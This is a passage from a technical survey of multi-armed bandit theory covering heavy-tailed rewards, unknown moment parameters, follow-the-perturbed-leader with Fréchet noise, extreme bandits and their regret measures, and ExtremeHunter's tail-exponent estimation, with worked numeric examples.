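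These rates depend on both the heaviness of the tail and the learner's ignorance of the distribution's shape. If the learner knew that rewards were exactly Pareto, it could use their logarithms, which have an exponential distribution, to estimate α with an error of order 1/√n. It could then calculate the mean from α, and about Δ^(-2) samples would be enough for any fixed α above 1.

When α is exactly 1, regret can grow exponentially in A/Δ. Do and Nguyen consider an arm that usually gives a slightly higher reward than its rival but has rare losses with the tail A/(x ln² x). Its mean is finite, but its moments of order above 1 are not. Their upper and lower bounds on regret both grow as e^(A/Δ) (ln n)/Δ, but the constants differ by a factor of about 3 × 10^70, so the bounds match only in their rate of growth.

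### Identifying the arm with the highest mean

Some learners only need to identify the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. Bubeck and colleagues suggest using their estimators in racing algorithms, which sample all remaining arms equally and drop an arm once its upper confidence bound falls below another arm's lower bound. The Robust UCB calculation still applies, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln n. Ignoring further logarithmic factors, an inferior arm i is sampled about u^(1/(p-1)) Δ_i^(-p/(p-1)) ln(1/δ) times, and the best arm is sampled about as often as the second-best arm.

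A small example shows why the power of Δ can't be improved. Suppose one arm always returns 0.1. The other arm either always returns 0, or returns 25 with probability 0.008 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0 or 0.2 and the gap is 0.1 in both cases. If the uncertain arm always returns 0, a procedure that uses no randomness of its own gets the same rewards every time, so it stops after some fixed number m of pulls of that arm, and it must recommend the constant arm. But if the uncertain arm can return 25, it still gives m zeros in a row with probability 0.992^m, and the procedure then wrongly makes the same recommendation. Keeping this risk below 5% requires m to be at least 373. With the two-point arm for p = 2, which returns 5 with probability 0.04, 74 pulls are enough for the same requirement. In general, the argument gives a lower bound of order Δ^(-p/(p-1)) ln(1/δ).

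The example also shows that the learner needs a moment bound to decide when to stop. Without one, the uncertain arm could give a reward of 0.2/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, for any small q. Its mean would still be 0.2, but the chance of seeing m zeros could be arbitrarily close to 1, so no fixed m would be safe.

A learner with a fixed budget doesn't have to decide when to stop, so it can work without the moment bound. It can pull each arm m times, divide the arm's rewards into about √m blocks, and compare the arms by their medians of means. The blocks grow with m, so for any p above 1 and any moment bound, their averages become accurate once m is large enough. From then on, the probability of a wrong recommendation is at most of order K exp(-√m/8). However, the learner has no way to determine how large m must be, so the reliability of its recommendation is unknown.

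### When the learner does not know the moments

Robust UCB needs both p and u to set its margin, even when it uses the median of means, which can be calculated without either. Both are hard to estimate because they depend on rare rewards. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bandit algorithms* that logarithmic regret is impossible without knowing them. If a rule's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of n on all problems in which each arm has some finite moment of order above 1, then its regret divided by ln n tends to infinity on every such problem with an inferior arm. This happens because moving a tiny probability to a sufficiently high reward can make an inferior arm the best one while leaving its samples almost unchanged. A rule that must allow for this has to keep returning to arms that look bad.

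The designer can make the excess over ln n as small as desired. Ashutosh and colleagues construct rules that use no moment information and widen the margin by a slowly growing function of time. A slower function gives lower regret in the long run, but its guarantee takes effect only at longer horizons.

Worst-case regret over all gaps increases much more when the parameters are unknown. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023) prove in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that no rule can match the known-parameter rate for all u, even if it knows p, or for all p, even if it knows that u = 1. For some p, a rule that knows only that u = 1 has regret larger by a factor of at least order n^(1/16), which is only about 2.4 at a million pulls.

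*Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) establishes the full trade-off between regret on a fixed problem and worst-case regret when the learner does not know u. For p = 2, the growth rate of regret on a fixed problem times the square of the worst-case growth rate must be at least of order n². A rule with almost logarithmic regret on each fixed problem therefore has worst-case regret that grows almost as fast as n. If the two rates are equal, both must be at least of order n^(2/3).

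The table gives the exponent of n in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. The column for unknown u covers rules that balance the two rates, and the last column covers rules that also keep the n^(2/3) guarantee for p = 2.

| Moment order p | p and u known: 1/p | Only p known: p/(2p − 1) | Neither known: (p + 2)/(3p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
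| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Genalti and Metelli achieve these rates with explore-then-commit. When neither p nor u is known, the learner explores all arms equally for slightly more than K^(1/3) n^(2/3) pulls in total, then commits to the arm with the highest median of means. With two arms and a million pulls, exploration takes about 13,300 pulls. If the gap is 0.1, this loses about 660 in reward, whether or not the arms have heavy tails. Regret grows more slowly than n for every fixed p above 1, but no rule can guarantee this uniformly as p approaches 1.

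### Assumptions that restore the known-parameter rates

Genalti and colleagues assume something about the shape of the rewards instead of their moments. Their condition, truncated non-positivity, requires the best arm's rewards with absolute value above M to contribute zero or less in total to its mean, for every threshold M. Cutting off large rewards then can't lower the best arm's expected estimate, so the learner doesn't overlook it. Their rule, AdaR-UCB, chooses the truncation threshold from one half of the data and calculates the mean and margin from the other half. It nearly matches Robust UCB's regret without needing p or u as inputs. The condition is plausible when the rare extreme outcomes are losses, but it excludes positive power-law rewards, whose largest values always add to the mean.

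Do and Nguyen's condition, which they call visibility, includes power-law rewards. After about 1/π pulls, the learner has typically seen none of the rewards in a set with total probability π, so its average misses their contribution to the mean. For every such set with π up to some limit q, visibility requires the missing amount to be at most a√(πV), where a is a constant and V is roughly the variance of the remaining rewards. Since √(πV) is the standard error of an average of 1/π of those remaining rewards, a margin based on the spread of the observed rewards can also cover the contribution of rewards not yet seen.

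Power-law arms with α between 1 and 2 pass this test because their largest reward is of the same order as the error of the sum. If we remove the rewards above a level L, then π is of order L^(-α), V is of order L^(2-α), and both the missing amount and √(πV) are of order L^(1-α). In the two-point arms of the lower bounds, by contrast, the better arm gives 0 every time once its rewards of 25 are removed, so the observed rewards have no spread from which to infer what is missing.

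Do and Nguyen's rule matches the known-parameter rates for every p without knowing p or u, but the learner still has to know a and q. The condition is close to necessary. They prove that if a rule has such a guarantee against a constant best arm, then for each distribution that violates a corresponding version of the condition, the rule's regret grows as a power of n on some problem involving that distribution. But the constants are very large. For Pareto arms with α from 1.5 up to 2, Do and Nguyen verify visibility with a of about 48 and q = 1/2313. Their bound then allows more than 115,000 ln n pulls of each inferior arm, so it offers no useful guarantee at a horizon of a million.

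### Why bounded rewards keep the usual rates

A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, whatever its distribution. Ordinary averages therefore have errors of order 1/√n, separating two means that differ by Δ takes at most order Δ^(-2) samples, and UCB1 has regret of order (ln n)/Δ. The endpoint exponent β doesn't change these powers, because no reward near the limit is large enough to dominate the sum. But β can affect the constants. A uniform reward on (0, 1), with β = 1, has variance 1/12, while a reward whose density falls linearly to zero at 1, with β = 2, has variance 1/18.

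The two-point arms that make heavy-tailed problems hard also have bounded rewards, but their upper limit grows as the gap shrinks. At p = 1.5, the limit is 25 for a gap of 0.1 and 2,500 for a gap of 0.01. In standard bounded problems, the limit stays fixed as the gap shrinks, so the usual rates hold.

The learner must also know the range. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, note that a rule that performs reasonably for every possible range can't have logarithmic regret, for the same reason as with unknown moments. An earlier rule by Hadiji and Stoltz, which they include in their comparison, achieves worst-case regret of order √n with an unknown range, but its regret on fixed problems must then also grow at least as fast as √n. Bounded rewards with an unknown range are still easier to handle than rewards with an unknown variance, for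 which the balanced rate is n^(2/3).

### Fréchet noise inside the algorithm

Fréchet tails also appear in bandit algorithms for problems with bounded rewards. These algorithms draw heavy-tailed random numbers and add them to their estimates to randomize their choices, so the tail exponent is a design choice rather than an unknown property of the arms. Achab and colleagues, by contrast, apply Robust UCB to thresholded rewards to find an arm whose rewards are heavy-tailed.

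The method is called follow-the-perturbed-leader. Its usual setting has losses between 0 and 1 rather than rewards, and an adversary may choose them in response to the learner's past choices. In round t, the learner picks the arm with the smallest value of

(estimated total loss so far) − r_i/η_t,

where r_i is fresh random noise for each arm and η_t shrinks as 1/√t. The learner sees only the loss of the chosen arm, so it divides that loss by an estimate of the probability of having chosen the arm. To get this estimate, it redraws the noise until the same arm wins again. The number of draws is, on average, one divided by the probability.

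Lee, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Fréchet-type Tail Distributions*, prove that Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader has regret of order √(Kn) against an adversary for a broad class of noise distributions with α above 1, including Fréchet and Pareto. This order is the best possible and removes a factor of √(ln K) from earlier guarantees for the method. The proof requires α above 1 because otherwise the expected maximum of the noise is infinite.

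With α = 2, the same rule also has regret of order (ln n)/Δ_i per inferior arm when losses are independent draws from fixed distributions and the best arm is unique. A rough calculation shows why this exponent is special. After t rounds, an inferior arm trails by about Δt, so the learner chooses it only if its noise exceeds a multiple of Δ√t, which has probability of order (Δ√t)^(-α). For α = 2 this is 1/(Δ²t), which adds up to (ln n)/Δ² pulls over n rounds. The learner pulls inferior arms too often if α is smaller, and so seldom if α is larger that their estimated losses become erratic. Lee and colleagues' regret bound is of order n^(1/4) for both α = 1.5 and α = 3, when the gaps and the number of arms are fixed.

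These results apply to noise that is never negative. *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems* (Lee, Ito and colleagues, 2025) extends them to noise that can take either sign, provided that its positive tail has exponent 2 and its negative tail is lighter, with either an exponent above 4 or exponential decay. If both tails have exponent 2, the paper proves the combined guarantee for two arms. For three or more, it gives a case that violates a condition the standard proof needs, which leaves open whether the guarantee holds.

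## Regret when only the largest reward counts

Unlike mean regret, a shortfall in the largest reward is not a sum of losses from individual pulls. Most pulls leave the largest reward unchanged, and the value of a pull depends on the largest reward so far and the number of pulls left. This makes it hard to define how well a learner has done, or even which arm it should have pulled.

### Extreme regret

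Cicirello and Smith posed the problem of maximizing a single reward in 2005, and Carpentier and Valko later introduced extreme regret to measure performance. Write M_n(k) for the largest of n rewards from arm k, and G_n for the largest reward the learner sees in n pulls. Then

extreme regret = max_k E[M_n(k)] − E[G_n].

Bhatt and colleagues say that extreme regret vanishes weakly if E[G_n] divided by the best arm's expected maximum tends to 1, and strongly if the difference between the two tends to 0.

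Even a learner that always pulls the worse arm can satisfy the weak form. Suppose two arms have normal rewards with variance 1 and means 0 and 1. A learner that always pulls the arm with mean 0 has an extreme regret of exactly 1 at every horizon. Both expected maxima grow without limit, so their ratio tends to 1 and the regret vanishes in the weak sense. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that one arm's expected maximum eventually exceeds every other arm's by a fixed factor.

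The strong form, by contrast, is demanding when tails are heavy. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) bounds the extreme regret of explore-then-commit by the sum of two terms. The first is the reduction in the best arm's expected maximum from using pulls for exploration, and the second is the probability of committing to a wrong arm multiplied by the best arm's expected maximum. For a power-law arm with α = 1.5, the first term vanishes only if the number of exploratory pulls grows more slowly than n^(1/3). The second vanishes only if the probability of a wrong choice falls faster than n^(-2/3), which is one in 10,000 at a million pulls. With α = 1.1, exploration must grow more slowly than n^(1/11), which is about 3.5 at a million pulls. A learner can satisfy this condition in the limit, but the limit is a poor guide to any horizon it will reach.

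Strongly vanishing regret is easier to achieve when tails are lighter. *An Asymptotically Optimal Algorithm for the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem* (Streeter and Smith, 2006) gives a strategy whose gap to the best single arm tends to zero when rewards follow extreme-value distributions. The strategy relies on a bound showing that on the order of K ln(K/δ) (ln n)²/ε² pulls are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm whose expected maximum is within ε of the best.

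Extreme regret is also hard to measure in simulations, because a few runs with enormous rewards dominate the average of G_n. Baudry and colleagues use a quantile instead. They calculate the best arm's expected maximum and find its percentile in the distribution of that arm's maximum. They then compare the expected maximum with the same percentile of the learner's results. For power-law arms at long horizons, the percentile is about the 80th when α = 1.5 and the 93rd when α = 1.1.

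### Bounded rewards and costs

When rewards are bounded, extreme regret vanishes for almost any learner. Let x* be the highest upper limit among the arms. No arm's expected maximum can exceed x*, and if a learner keeps sampling the arm with this limit, its largest observed reward approaches x*. Any policy that samples every arm infinitely often therefore has strongly vanishing regret. Kikkawa and Ohno (2022), in *Materials Discovery using Max K-Armed Bandit*, point out that even random search is therefore asymptotically optimal.

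Suppose one arm gives rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nine others always give 0. After 10,000 pulls divided equally among the arms, the learner's expected maximum is 0.999, compared with 0.9999 if it had pulled only the best arm. The extreme regret is the difference, 0.0009, even though nine tenths of the pulls were useless. If all ten arms had the same upper limit, a learner that pulled only one of them would also have low extreme regret.

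*No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2016) demonstrates another weakness of the ratio form, using costs between 0 and 1. The goal is now to get the smallest cost, and the ratio compares the learner's expected smallest cost with that of an oracle, an ideal player who knows the distributions. In both of the paper's examples, the learner wastes its first pull on an arm that always costs 1 and then pulls the better arm for the rest of the game.

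In the first example, the better arm has a cost of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. After one early mistake, the learner's expected smallest cost is p^(n-1) and the oracle's is p^n, so the ratio is 1/p at every horizon, or 10 when p = 0.1. In the second example, the better arm's costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After the same mistake, the learner's expected smallest cost is 1/n and the oracle's is 1/(n + 1), so the ratio tends to 1 as n grows.

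The learner makes the same mistake in both examples, but the ratio compares two numbers that both tend to zero, so it depends on how fast each one does. If we turn each cost c into a reward 1 − c, the ratio of expected maxima tends to 1 in both examples. Adding 1 to every cost also makes the ratio tend to 1. A good measure of the learner's choices should not depend on such changes.

### Comparing times instead of rewards

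Nishihara and colleagues therefore compare how long the learner and the oracle take to do equally well. For rewards, their measure is

R_n = (1/n) × (the smallest m for which E[G_m] is at least the oracle's expected maximum after n pulls).

Nishihara and colleagues also call this ratio "extreme regret", but "time ratio" avoids confusion with the difference above. In both earlier examples, the learner needs n + 1 pulls to match n pulls by the oracle, a time ratio of (n + 1)/n. Shifting the rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant does not change the ratio. They say a policy achieves "no extreme regret" if, for every set of distributions and every ε > 0, the time ratio is eventually at most 1 + ε.

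The same comparison applies to total reward. If the best mean μ* is positive, a learner with mean regret R needs about R/μ* extra rounds to match the oracle's total reward. The learner's time ratio tends to 1 whenever mean regret grows more slowly than n, as it does for UCB1.

The growth formulas convert the number of pulls into the largest reward. The table assumes that the learner always needs r times as many pulls as the oracle.

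| Tail | Effect on the learner's expected maximum | Example with r = 2 | Weakly vanishing? | Strongly vanishing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | multiplied by r^(-1/α) | 29% lower for α = 2 | no | no |
| Exponential | lowered by (ln r)/λ | 0.69 lower for λ = 1 | yes | no |
| Bounded | shortfall from the limit multiplied by r^(1/β) | shortfall doubled for β = 1 | yes | yes |

For power-law arms, weakly vanishing regret is equivalent to a time ratio that tends to 1. For exponential arms, strongly vanishing regret is equivalent to the same condition. For bounded arms, both forms of extreme regret vanish even if the learner always takes twice as long.

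### Three oracles

All these measures compare the learner with an oracle. For total reward, the oracle pulls the arm with the highest mean in every round. For the largest reward, Nishihara and colleagues consider three possible oracle strategies.

Extreme regret is defined relative to the single-arm oracle, which always pulls the arm with the highest expected maximum over n pulls. The optimal oracle follows the policy with the highest expected maximum, which may switch arms depending on the rewards so far. Both oracles need to know the horizon. The greedy oracle, which does not need the horizon, pulls the arm with the largest expected improvement on the current record y. For an arm with reward X, this improvement is the integral of P(X > u) over u ≥ y.

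If one arm is at least as likely as every other to exceed each level, all three oracles pull that arm. Otherwise they can differ, even with two pulls. In an example by Nishihara and colleagues, restated here for rewards, a safe arm always pays 1/2, and a risky arm pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The expected maximum is

- 1/2 from two pulls of the safe arm
- 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16 from two pulls of the risky arm
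- (1/4) × 1 + (3/4) × (1/2) = 5/8 from one pull of each.

A second pull of the safe arm adds nothing, but one pull guarantees a reward of 1/2 if the risky arm fails. A learner that pulls each arm once has an extreme regret of −1/8, so the single-arm oracle is not an upper limit on performance. The greedy oracle finds the best plan here. It pulls the safe arm first because that arm has the higher mean, then the risky arm because only that arm can improve on 1/2.

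But the greedy oracle can also do worse than the single-arm oracle. Suppose arm A gives 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while arm B gives 1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.4. The means are 0.45 and 0.4, so the greedy oracle starts with A. It then pulls B if A returned 0.5 and A again if A returned 0. Its expected maximum over two pulls is 0.585, but pulling B twice gives 0.6. The optimal oracle starts with B and switches to A only if B returns 0, which gives 0.62.

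Mixing also helps when two arms, with distribution functions F and H, are equally good over a given horizon n. If the learner pulls each arm n/2 times, the probability that its maximum is at most x is the geometric mean of F(x)^n and H(x)^n. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the expected maximum from mixing is at least the average of the two arms' expected maxima, and strictly higher unless the arms have the same distribution.

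### A best arm for each horizon

Two power-law arms can be equally good at one horizon and very different at others. Consider a Pareto arm with α = 2 and C = 1, and another with α = 2.5 and C = 10. By the growth formula, their expected maxima are about

- √n × Γ(0.5) = 1.772 n^0.5
- (10n)^0.4 × Γ(0.6) = 3.741 n^0.4.

The two arms' expected maxima are equal when n^0.1 = 3.741/1.772 = 2.11, or n = 2.11^10, which is about 1,750. At 100 pulls, the expected maximum is 17.7 for the first arm and 23.6 for the second. At 100,000 pulls, it is 560 for the first arm and 374 for the second. At the crossing point, using either arm alone gives about 74.2, and dividing the pulls equally between them gives about 74.6.

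In this case, a learner that knew both distributions exactly would still need to know the horizon to decide which arm to pull. The greedy oracle uses the record instead. The expected improvement on a record y is 1/y from the first arm and 6.67/y^1.5 from the second. The oracle therefore pulls the second arm until the record passes about 44, which takes 1,317 pulls on average, and then pulls only the first.

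Kikkawa and Ohno point out that this oracle is a poor benchmark when its record differs from the learner's. If the oracle's record is 60 and the learner's is 30, the oracle pulls the first arm next, but the second arm offers the learner a larger expected improvement. They therefore propose an oracle that works from the learner's own record. They argue that if the expected improvement from one more pull is at most of order 1/n, a learner whose departures from this oracle's choices grow more slowly in number than n loses only a negligible share of the expected maximum. Normal rewards satisfy this condition, but power-law rewards do not, because their expected improvement is of order n^(-(1-1/α)).

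The best arm can change at a point far beyond any practical horizon. Kikkawa and Ohno give an example with three normal arms with means 0, −1 and −15 and standard deviations 0.1, 0.5 and 2. The second arm overtakes the first at about 100 pulls. The third arm is best in the limit, but their bounds guarantee its lead only from about 4 × 10^202 pulls, and even a direct calculation puts the change near 10^20. A learner with asymptotically vanishing regret must therefore eventually favor the third arm, although it is not worth pulling within any practical horizon.

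With infinitely many arms, there may be no best arm even in the limit. In another example by Nishihara and colleagues, each s between 0 and 1 has an arm that pays 1 − s with probability s and 0 otherwise. An arm with a smaller s pays a slightly larger reward less often. The best s for n pulls is about (ln n)/n, which is 0.045 for 100 pulls and 0.0009 for 10,000, so each horizon has a different best arm.

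### The impossibility theorem

When large rewards are rare, it is also hard to learn which arm is better. *A Simple Distribution-Free Approach to the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem* (Streeter and Smith, 2006) describes two arms that pay either 1/2 or 1. One pays 1 with probability 0.001 and the other with probability 0.005, but the learner does not know which is which. It learns nothing useful until it first sees a 1, and by then it can't improve its maximum. Over 1,000 pulls, pulling only the better arm yields at least one 1 with probability 99.3%, while alternating between the arms does so with probability 95.1%.

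Nishihara and colleagues turn this kind of difficulty into a general theorem. Its premises are as follows.

- The learner follows any fixed policy that chooses each arm on the basis of its earlier choices and rewards.
- Each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The distributions may have any shape, and we may choose them after seeing the policy.
- The benchmark is the single-arm oracle, which knows the distributions and the horizon.
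- The measure of performance is the time ratio, in the limit of long horizons.

For every policy, there are K distributions on which the time ratio repeatedly reaches K, or comes arbitrarily close to it, at ever longer horizons. At those horizons, the learner needs about K times as many pulls as the oracle. The distributions depend on the policy, and the learner may do much better at other horizons. Replacing the single-arm oracle with the optimal oracle would only make the comparison harder for the learner.

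The factor K arises even when only one arm can give a nonzero reward. Suppose that this arm gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that the other K − 1 arms always give 0. Until the learner sees a 1, all its rewards are 0, so a deterministic policy pulls the arms in a fixed order that doesn't depend on which arm can give a 1. After m pulls, at least one arm has been pulled at most m/K times, and since there are finitely many arms, this must hold for some particular arm at infinitely many values of m. If that arm is the one that can give a 1, then at those values of m the learner has seen only zeros with probability at least (1 − p)^(m/K). The oracle reaches a failure probability of (1 − p)^(m/K) after only m/K pulls.

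This argument depends entirely on runs in which the learner never finds the prize, and those runs soon become too rare to matter. In Streeter and Smith's example, alternating has a time ratio of 5/3 at long horizons, even though after 10,000 pulls an alternating learner has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of never having seen a 1. So while extreme regret can be too lenient, the time ratio can be too strict.

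The construction by Nishihara and colleagues is more troubling because the search never ends. It uses an infinite series of prizes, each closer to the limit of 1 but far rarer than the one before. Prize i is a reward of 1 − q_i, which one of the K arms gives with probability q_i. When an arm gives no prize, the reward is 0. For two arms, the first three probabilities are q_1 = 1/16, q_2 = 1/65,536 and q_3 ≈ 4.5 × 10^(-44).

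Over a horizon of ln(1/q_i)/q_i pulls (about 727,000 for the second prize), an oracle that pulls only the arm with prize i misses it with probability at most q_i, so its expected shortfall from 1 is less than 2q_i. A learner that misses the prize has a shortfall of at least q_(i-1), unless it finds an even rarer prize, which is very unlikely. Because q_(i-1) is far larger than q_i, the learner's chance of missing prize i must be almost as small as the oracle's, which requires almost as many pulls of the right arm.

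The learner can't tell which arm that is from earlier prizes, because the construction assigns each prize to an arm independently and at random. As with a single prize, at least one of the K possible positions gets no more than about 1/K of the learner's pulls. Each prize is in such a position with probability at least 1/K, so the probability that infinitely many prizes are in such positions is also at least 1/K. The policy therefore fails infinitely often under some fixed assignment. Knowing the horizon would not help the learner locate the next prize.

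Here the delay also affects ordinary runs. With two arms and 65,536 pulls, the oracle has a 63% chance of finding the second prize, compared with 39% for a learner that divides its pulls equally. But this difference has little effect on the largest reward, because the second prize raises it only from 15/16 to just below 1, and all later prizes together add less than 1/65,536.

No policy can have a better worst case than equal sampling. After Kn pulls in rotation, the learner has pulled the oracle's arm n times, and the other arms can only raise its maximum. Its time ratio is therefore at most K at every horizon and for all distributions with finite expected maxima. The resulting loss in expected maximum, relative to the oracle, depends on the tail. If one of ten arms is power-law with α = 2 and the rest are useless, equal sampling loses 68%. If the useful arm is instead exponential with rate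 1, the loss levels off at about 2.3 in absolute terms.

### What a tail assumption changes

A tail assumption contradicts the second premise, that the distributions may have any shape. In the construction, the learner can infer nothing about better rewards from those it has seen, because the probability of a reward within ε of the limit stays constant as ε falls from just below 1/65,536 to 4.5 × 10^(-44), and then drops abruptly. Under a power-law tail, the learner can predict the frequency of larger rewards from the frequency of moderately large ones, so it can compare arms at levels it has already observed.

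If each tail is close to C x^(-α) at high levels and no two arms have the same α and C, one arm is best at every sufficiently long horizon. For such arms, Carpentier and Valko's learner achieves weakly vanishing regret under the second-order Pareto condition with α above 1, so its time ratio tends to 1 by the conversion above. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the prize distributions do not satisfy the condition. Regular variation alone does not guarantee that one arm is eventually best. For example, the tail x^(-2) (2 + sin(ln ln x)) is regularly varying but crosses 2x^(-2) infinitely often. Without assuming a power law, Baudry and colleagues guarantee a best arm by requiring one arm's tail to exceed each of the others by a fixed factor at high levels.

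For bounded rewards, the assumption must concern the probability of rewards near the upper limit. In *Put CASH on Bandits*, Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025) respond directly to the theorem. They assume continuous distributions and define L as the largest constant such that a reward lies within ε of its arm's limit with probability at least Lε. Requiring a positive L excludes the prize construction, where this probability divided by ε comes arbitrarily close to zero and so L = 0. Their analysis also needs a positive gap between the best arm's expected maximum and those of the other arms, whereas arms that share the infinite series of prizes all have the same limit.

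MaxUCB pulls the arm with the highest sum of its largest reward so far and a bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more often. Suppose there are K arms and the learner knows the horizon n, the smallest gap, and the constant L in the lower bound on the best arm's tail. MaxUCB then pulls each inferior arm on the order of √n ln n times on average, and its extreme regret is at most of order K (ln n)/√n. Equal sampling has a better guarantee under the same tail bound. It pulls the best arm about n/K times, which keeps its extreme regret below K/(Ln). With ten arms, L = 1 and 10,000 pulls, the bound is 0.001 for equal sampling and 0.92 for MaxUCB, ignoring the constant factor in MaxUCB's bound.

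The bound on pulls does not show that MaxUCB's time ratio tends to 1 either. It still allows the learner to neglect the best arm with a probability of order (ln n)/√n, and the loss in those runs could far exceed the oracle's shortfall, which is of order 1/n. A positive L rules out the known counterexample, but it does not prove that the learner can match the oracle. The evidence for choosing MaxUCB over equal sampling comes mainly from experiments with hyperparameter tuning.

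## Finding the heaviest tail by estimating its exponent

If a learner knows the form of each arm's tail, it can predict each arm's expected maximum over the whole horizon from past rewards and pull the arm with the highest prediction. The earliest algorithms of this kind assume a known form for the entire reward distribution. Later ones assume a power law only for large rewards, so they must also determine which rewards count as large.

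### Algorithms that assume an exact distribution

Cicirello and Smith studied the problem to choose among search heuristics for scheduling and, according to Carpentier and Valko, assumed that rewards follow a Gumbel or Fréchet distribution exactly. Their analysis implies that the learner should pull the arm that looks best at a rate that grows double exponentially relative to the other arms. They do this with Boltzmann exploration, which pulls each arm with a probability proportional to exp(v/τ), where v is the arm's estimated value and τ is a temperature that falls over time. If one arm's estimated value exceeds another's by d, it is exp(d/τ) times as likely to be pulled. When τ falls as e^(-ct), this ratio grows as exp(d e^(ct)), which is double exponential. In two scheduling domains, this rate gave better results than faster and slower ones.

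The Gumbel distribution shows why Streeter and Smith's method needs on the order of (ln n)²/ε² pulls, where ε is the permitted error in the expected maximum. The expected maximum of n Gumbel rewards with mean μ and scale s is μ + s ln n, so any error in the estimate of s is multiplied by ln n in the prediction. The learner must therefore estimate s to within about ε/ln n, which takes on the order of (ln n)²/ε² samples.

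Such precise predictions are possible because every reward, even an ordinary one, provides information about the tail. But if the assumed distribution fits ordinary rewards and not extreme ones, the prediction can be far off. Carpentier and Valko think rewards are unlikely to follow an exact extreme-value distribution in practice. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, relies instead on the second-order Pareto condition, which requires the tail to lie within C′ x^(-α(1+ρ)) of C x^(-α).

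### How ExtremeHunter estimates a tail

ExtremeHunter needs estimates of 1/α and C for each arm. Several estimators of 1/α would work. The one Carpentier and Valko suggest comes from Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient*. It counts the rewards above two levels, e^k and e^(k+1), and estimates α by

ln(number above e^k) − ln(number above e^(k+1)).

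Under an exact power law, the probability of exceeding the higher level is e^(-α) times the probability of exceeding the lower one, so the difference in logarithms equals α, apart from random error.

Choosing k involves a compromise, because few rewards exceed a high level, but the power law may be inaccurate at a low one. The Burr tail (1 + √x)^(-4), which has α = 2 and ρ = 1/4, illustrates the problem. The table shows what to expect from a million rewards.

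| Levels | Expected numbers above them | Typical estimate of α | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2.7 | 62,500 and 20,317 | 1.12 | 0.006 |
| 7.4 and 20 | 5,232 and 1,108 | 1.55 | 0.03 |
| 55 and 148 | 202 and 33 | 1.81 | 0.16 |
| 148 and 403 | 33 and 5 | 1.88 | 0.41 |

The estimate with the smallest random error is the worst of the four, and a learner that used it would greatly overestimate the arm's expected maximum. Levels 55 and 148 give the best compromise, so the learner uses only about 200 of its million rewards.

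Carpentier and Kim bound the two sources of error separately. If T is the number of rewards from the arm, the random error is at most of order √(e^(kα)/T), apart from a factor that depends on the confidence level, and the error from the imperfect power law is at most of order e^(-kαρ). The two are equal when e^k is about T^(1/(α(2ρ+1))). Both are then of order

T^(-ρ/(2ρ+1)).

For an exact Pareto tail, ρ is infinite and the error falls as 1/√T. With ρ = 1 it falls as T^(-1/3), and with ρ = 1/4 only as T^(-1/6). Peter Hall and Alan Welsh proved in 1984 that no estimator has a better rate over all tails that satisfy the second-order condition with a given ρ.

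ExtremeHunter estimates C from the fraction of rewards above a single level. Let b be a known lower bound on ρ across all arms, and let h be the estimate of 1/α. The learner finds the fraction of rewards above T^(h/(2b+1)) and multiplies it by T^(1/(2b+1)). If h is correct, the probability of exceeding this level is about C T^(-1/(2b+1)), so the product is about C. Errors in h shift the level, which makes the estimate of C less accurate by a further logarithmic factor.

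### The optimistic index

The learner adds a safety margin to each estimate. With b in place of the unknown ρ, the margins are

- for 1/α: w = D √(ln(1/δ)) T^(-b/(2b+1))
- for C: v = E √(ln(T/δ)) (ln T) T^(-b/(2b+1)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure, and D and E are constants that depend on the arms. The learner then enters the raised values into the formula for the expected maximum. If c is the estimate of C, the arm's index is

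((c + v) n)^(h+w) Γ(1 − h − w).

When 1 − h − w is zero or negative, the index is infinite. After an initial phase, the learner pulls the arm with the highest index in each round. This applies the optimism of UCB1 to the expected maximum over n pulls instead of the mean.

The index is very sensitive to the margin for 1/α. For an arm with α = 1.5 and C = 1, both estimated exactly, the expected maximum at a horizon of 100,000 is about 5,800. A margin of 0.05 for 1/α raises the index to about 12,200, even with no margin for C, and a margin of 1/3 makes it infinite.

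ExtremeHunter therefore starts by pulling every arm N times, where

N = A (ln n)^(2(2b+1)/b)

and A is another constant that depends on the arms. The exponent follows from the accuracy that the index requires. An error of w in 1/α multiplies the predicted maximum by about n^w = exp(w ln n), so w must be small compared with 1/ln n. The margin also contains √(ln(1/δ)), and Carpentier and Valko choose δ so small that this factor is approximately ln n. The learner therefore needs (ln n)² N^(-b/(2b+1)) to be below a constant, and solving for N gives the formula.

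Smaller values of b allow a wider range of tails but make the initial phase longer. The next table omits constants and the logarithmic factor in the margin.

| b | Margin for 1/α after 10,000 pulls | Initial pulls per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.22 | (ln n)^12 |
| 1/2 | 0.10 | (ln n)^8 |
| 1 | 0.046 | (ln n)^6 |
| 2 | 0.025 | (ln n)^5 |
| very large | 0.01 | (ln n)^4 |

These powers are large. For n = 100,000, (ln n)^6 is about 2.3 million. With A = 1, b = 1 and three arms, the initial phase fits within the horizon only once n reaches about 126 million. The algorithm is usable at shorter horizons only if A is small, but the theory gives the learner no way to calculate A without knowing the arms.

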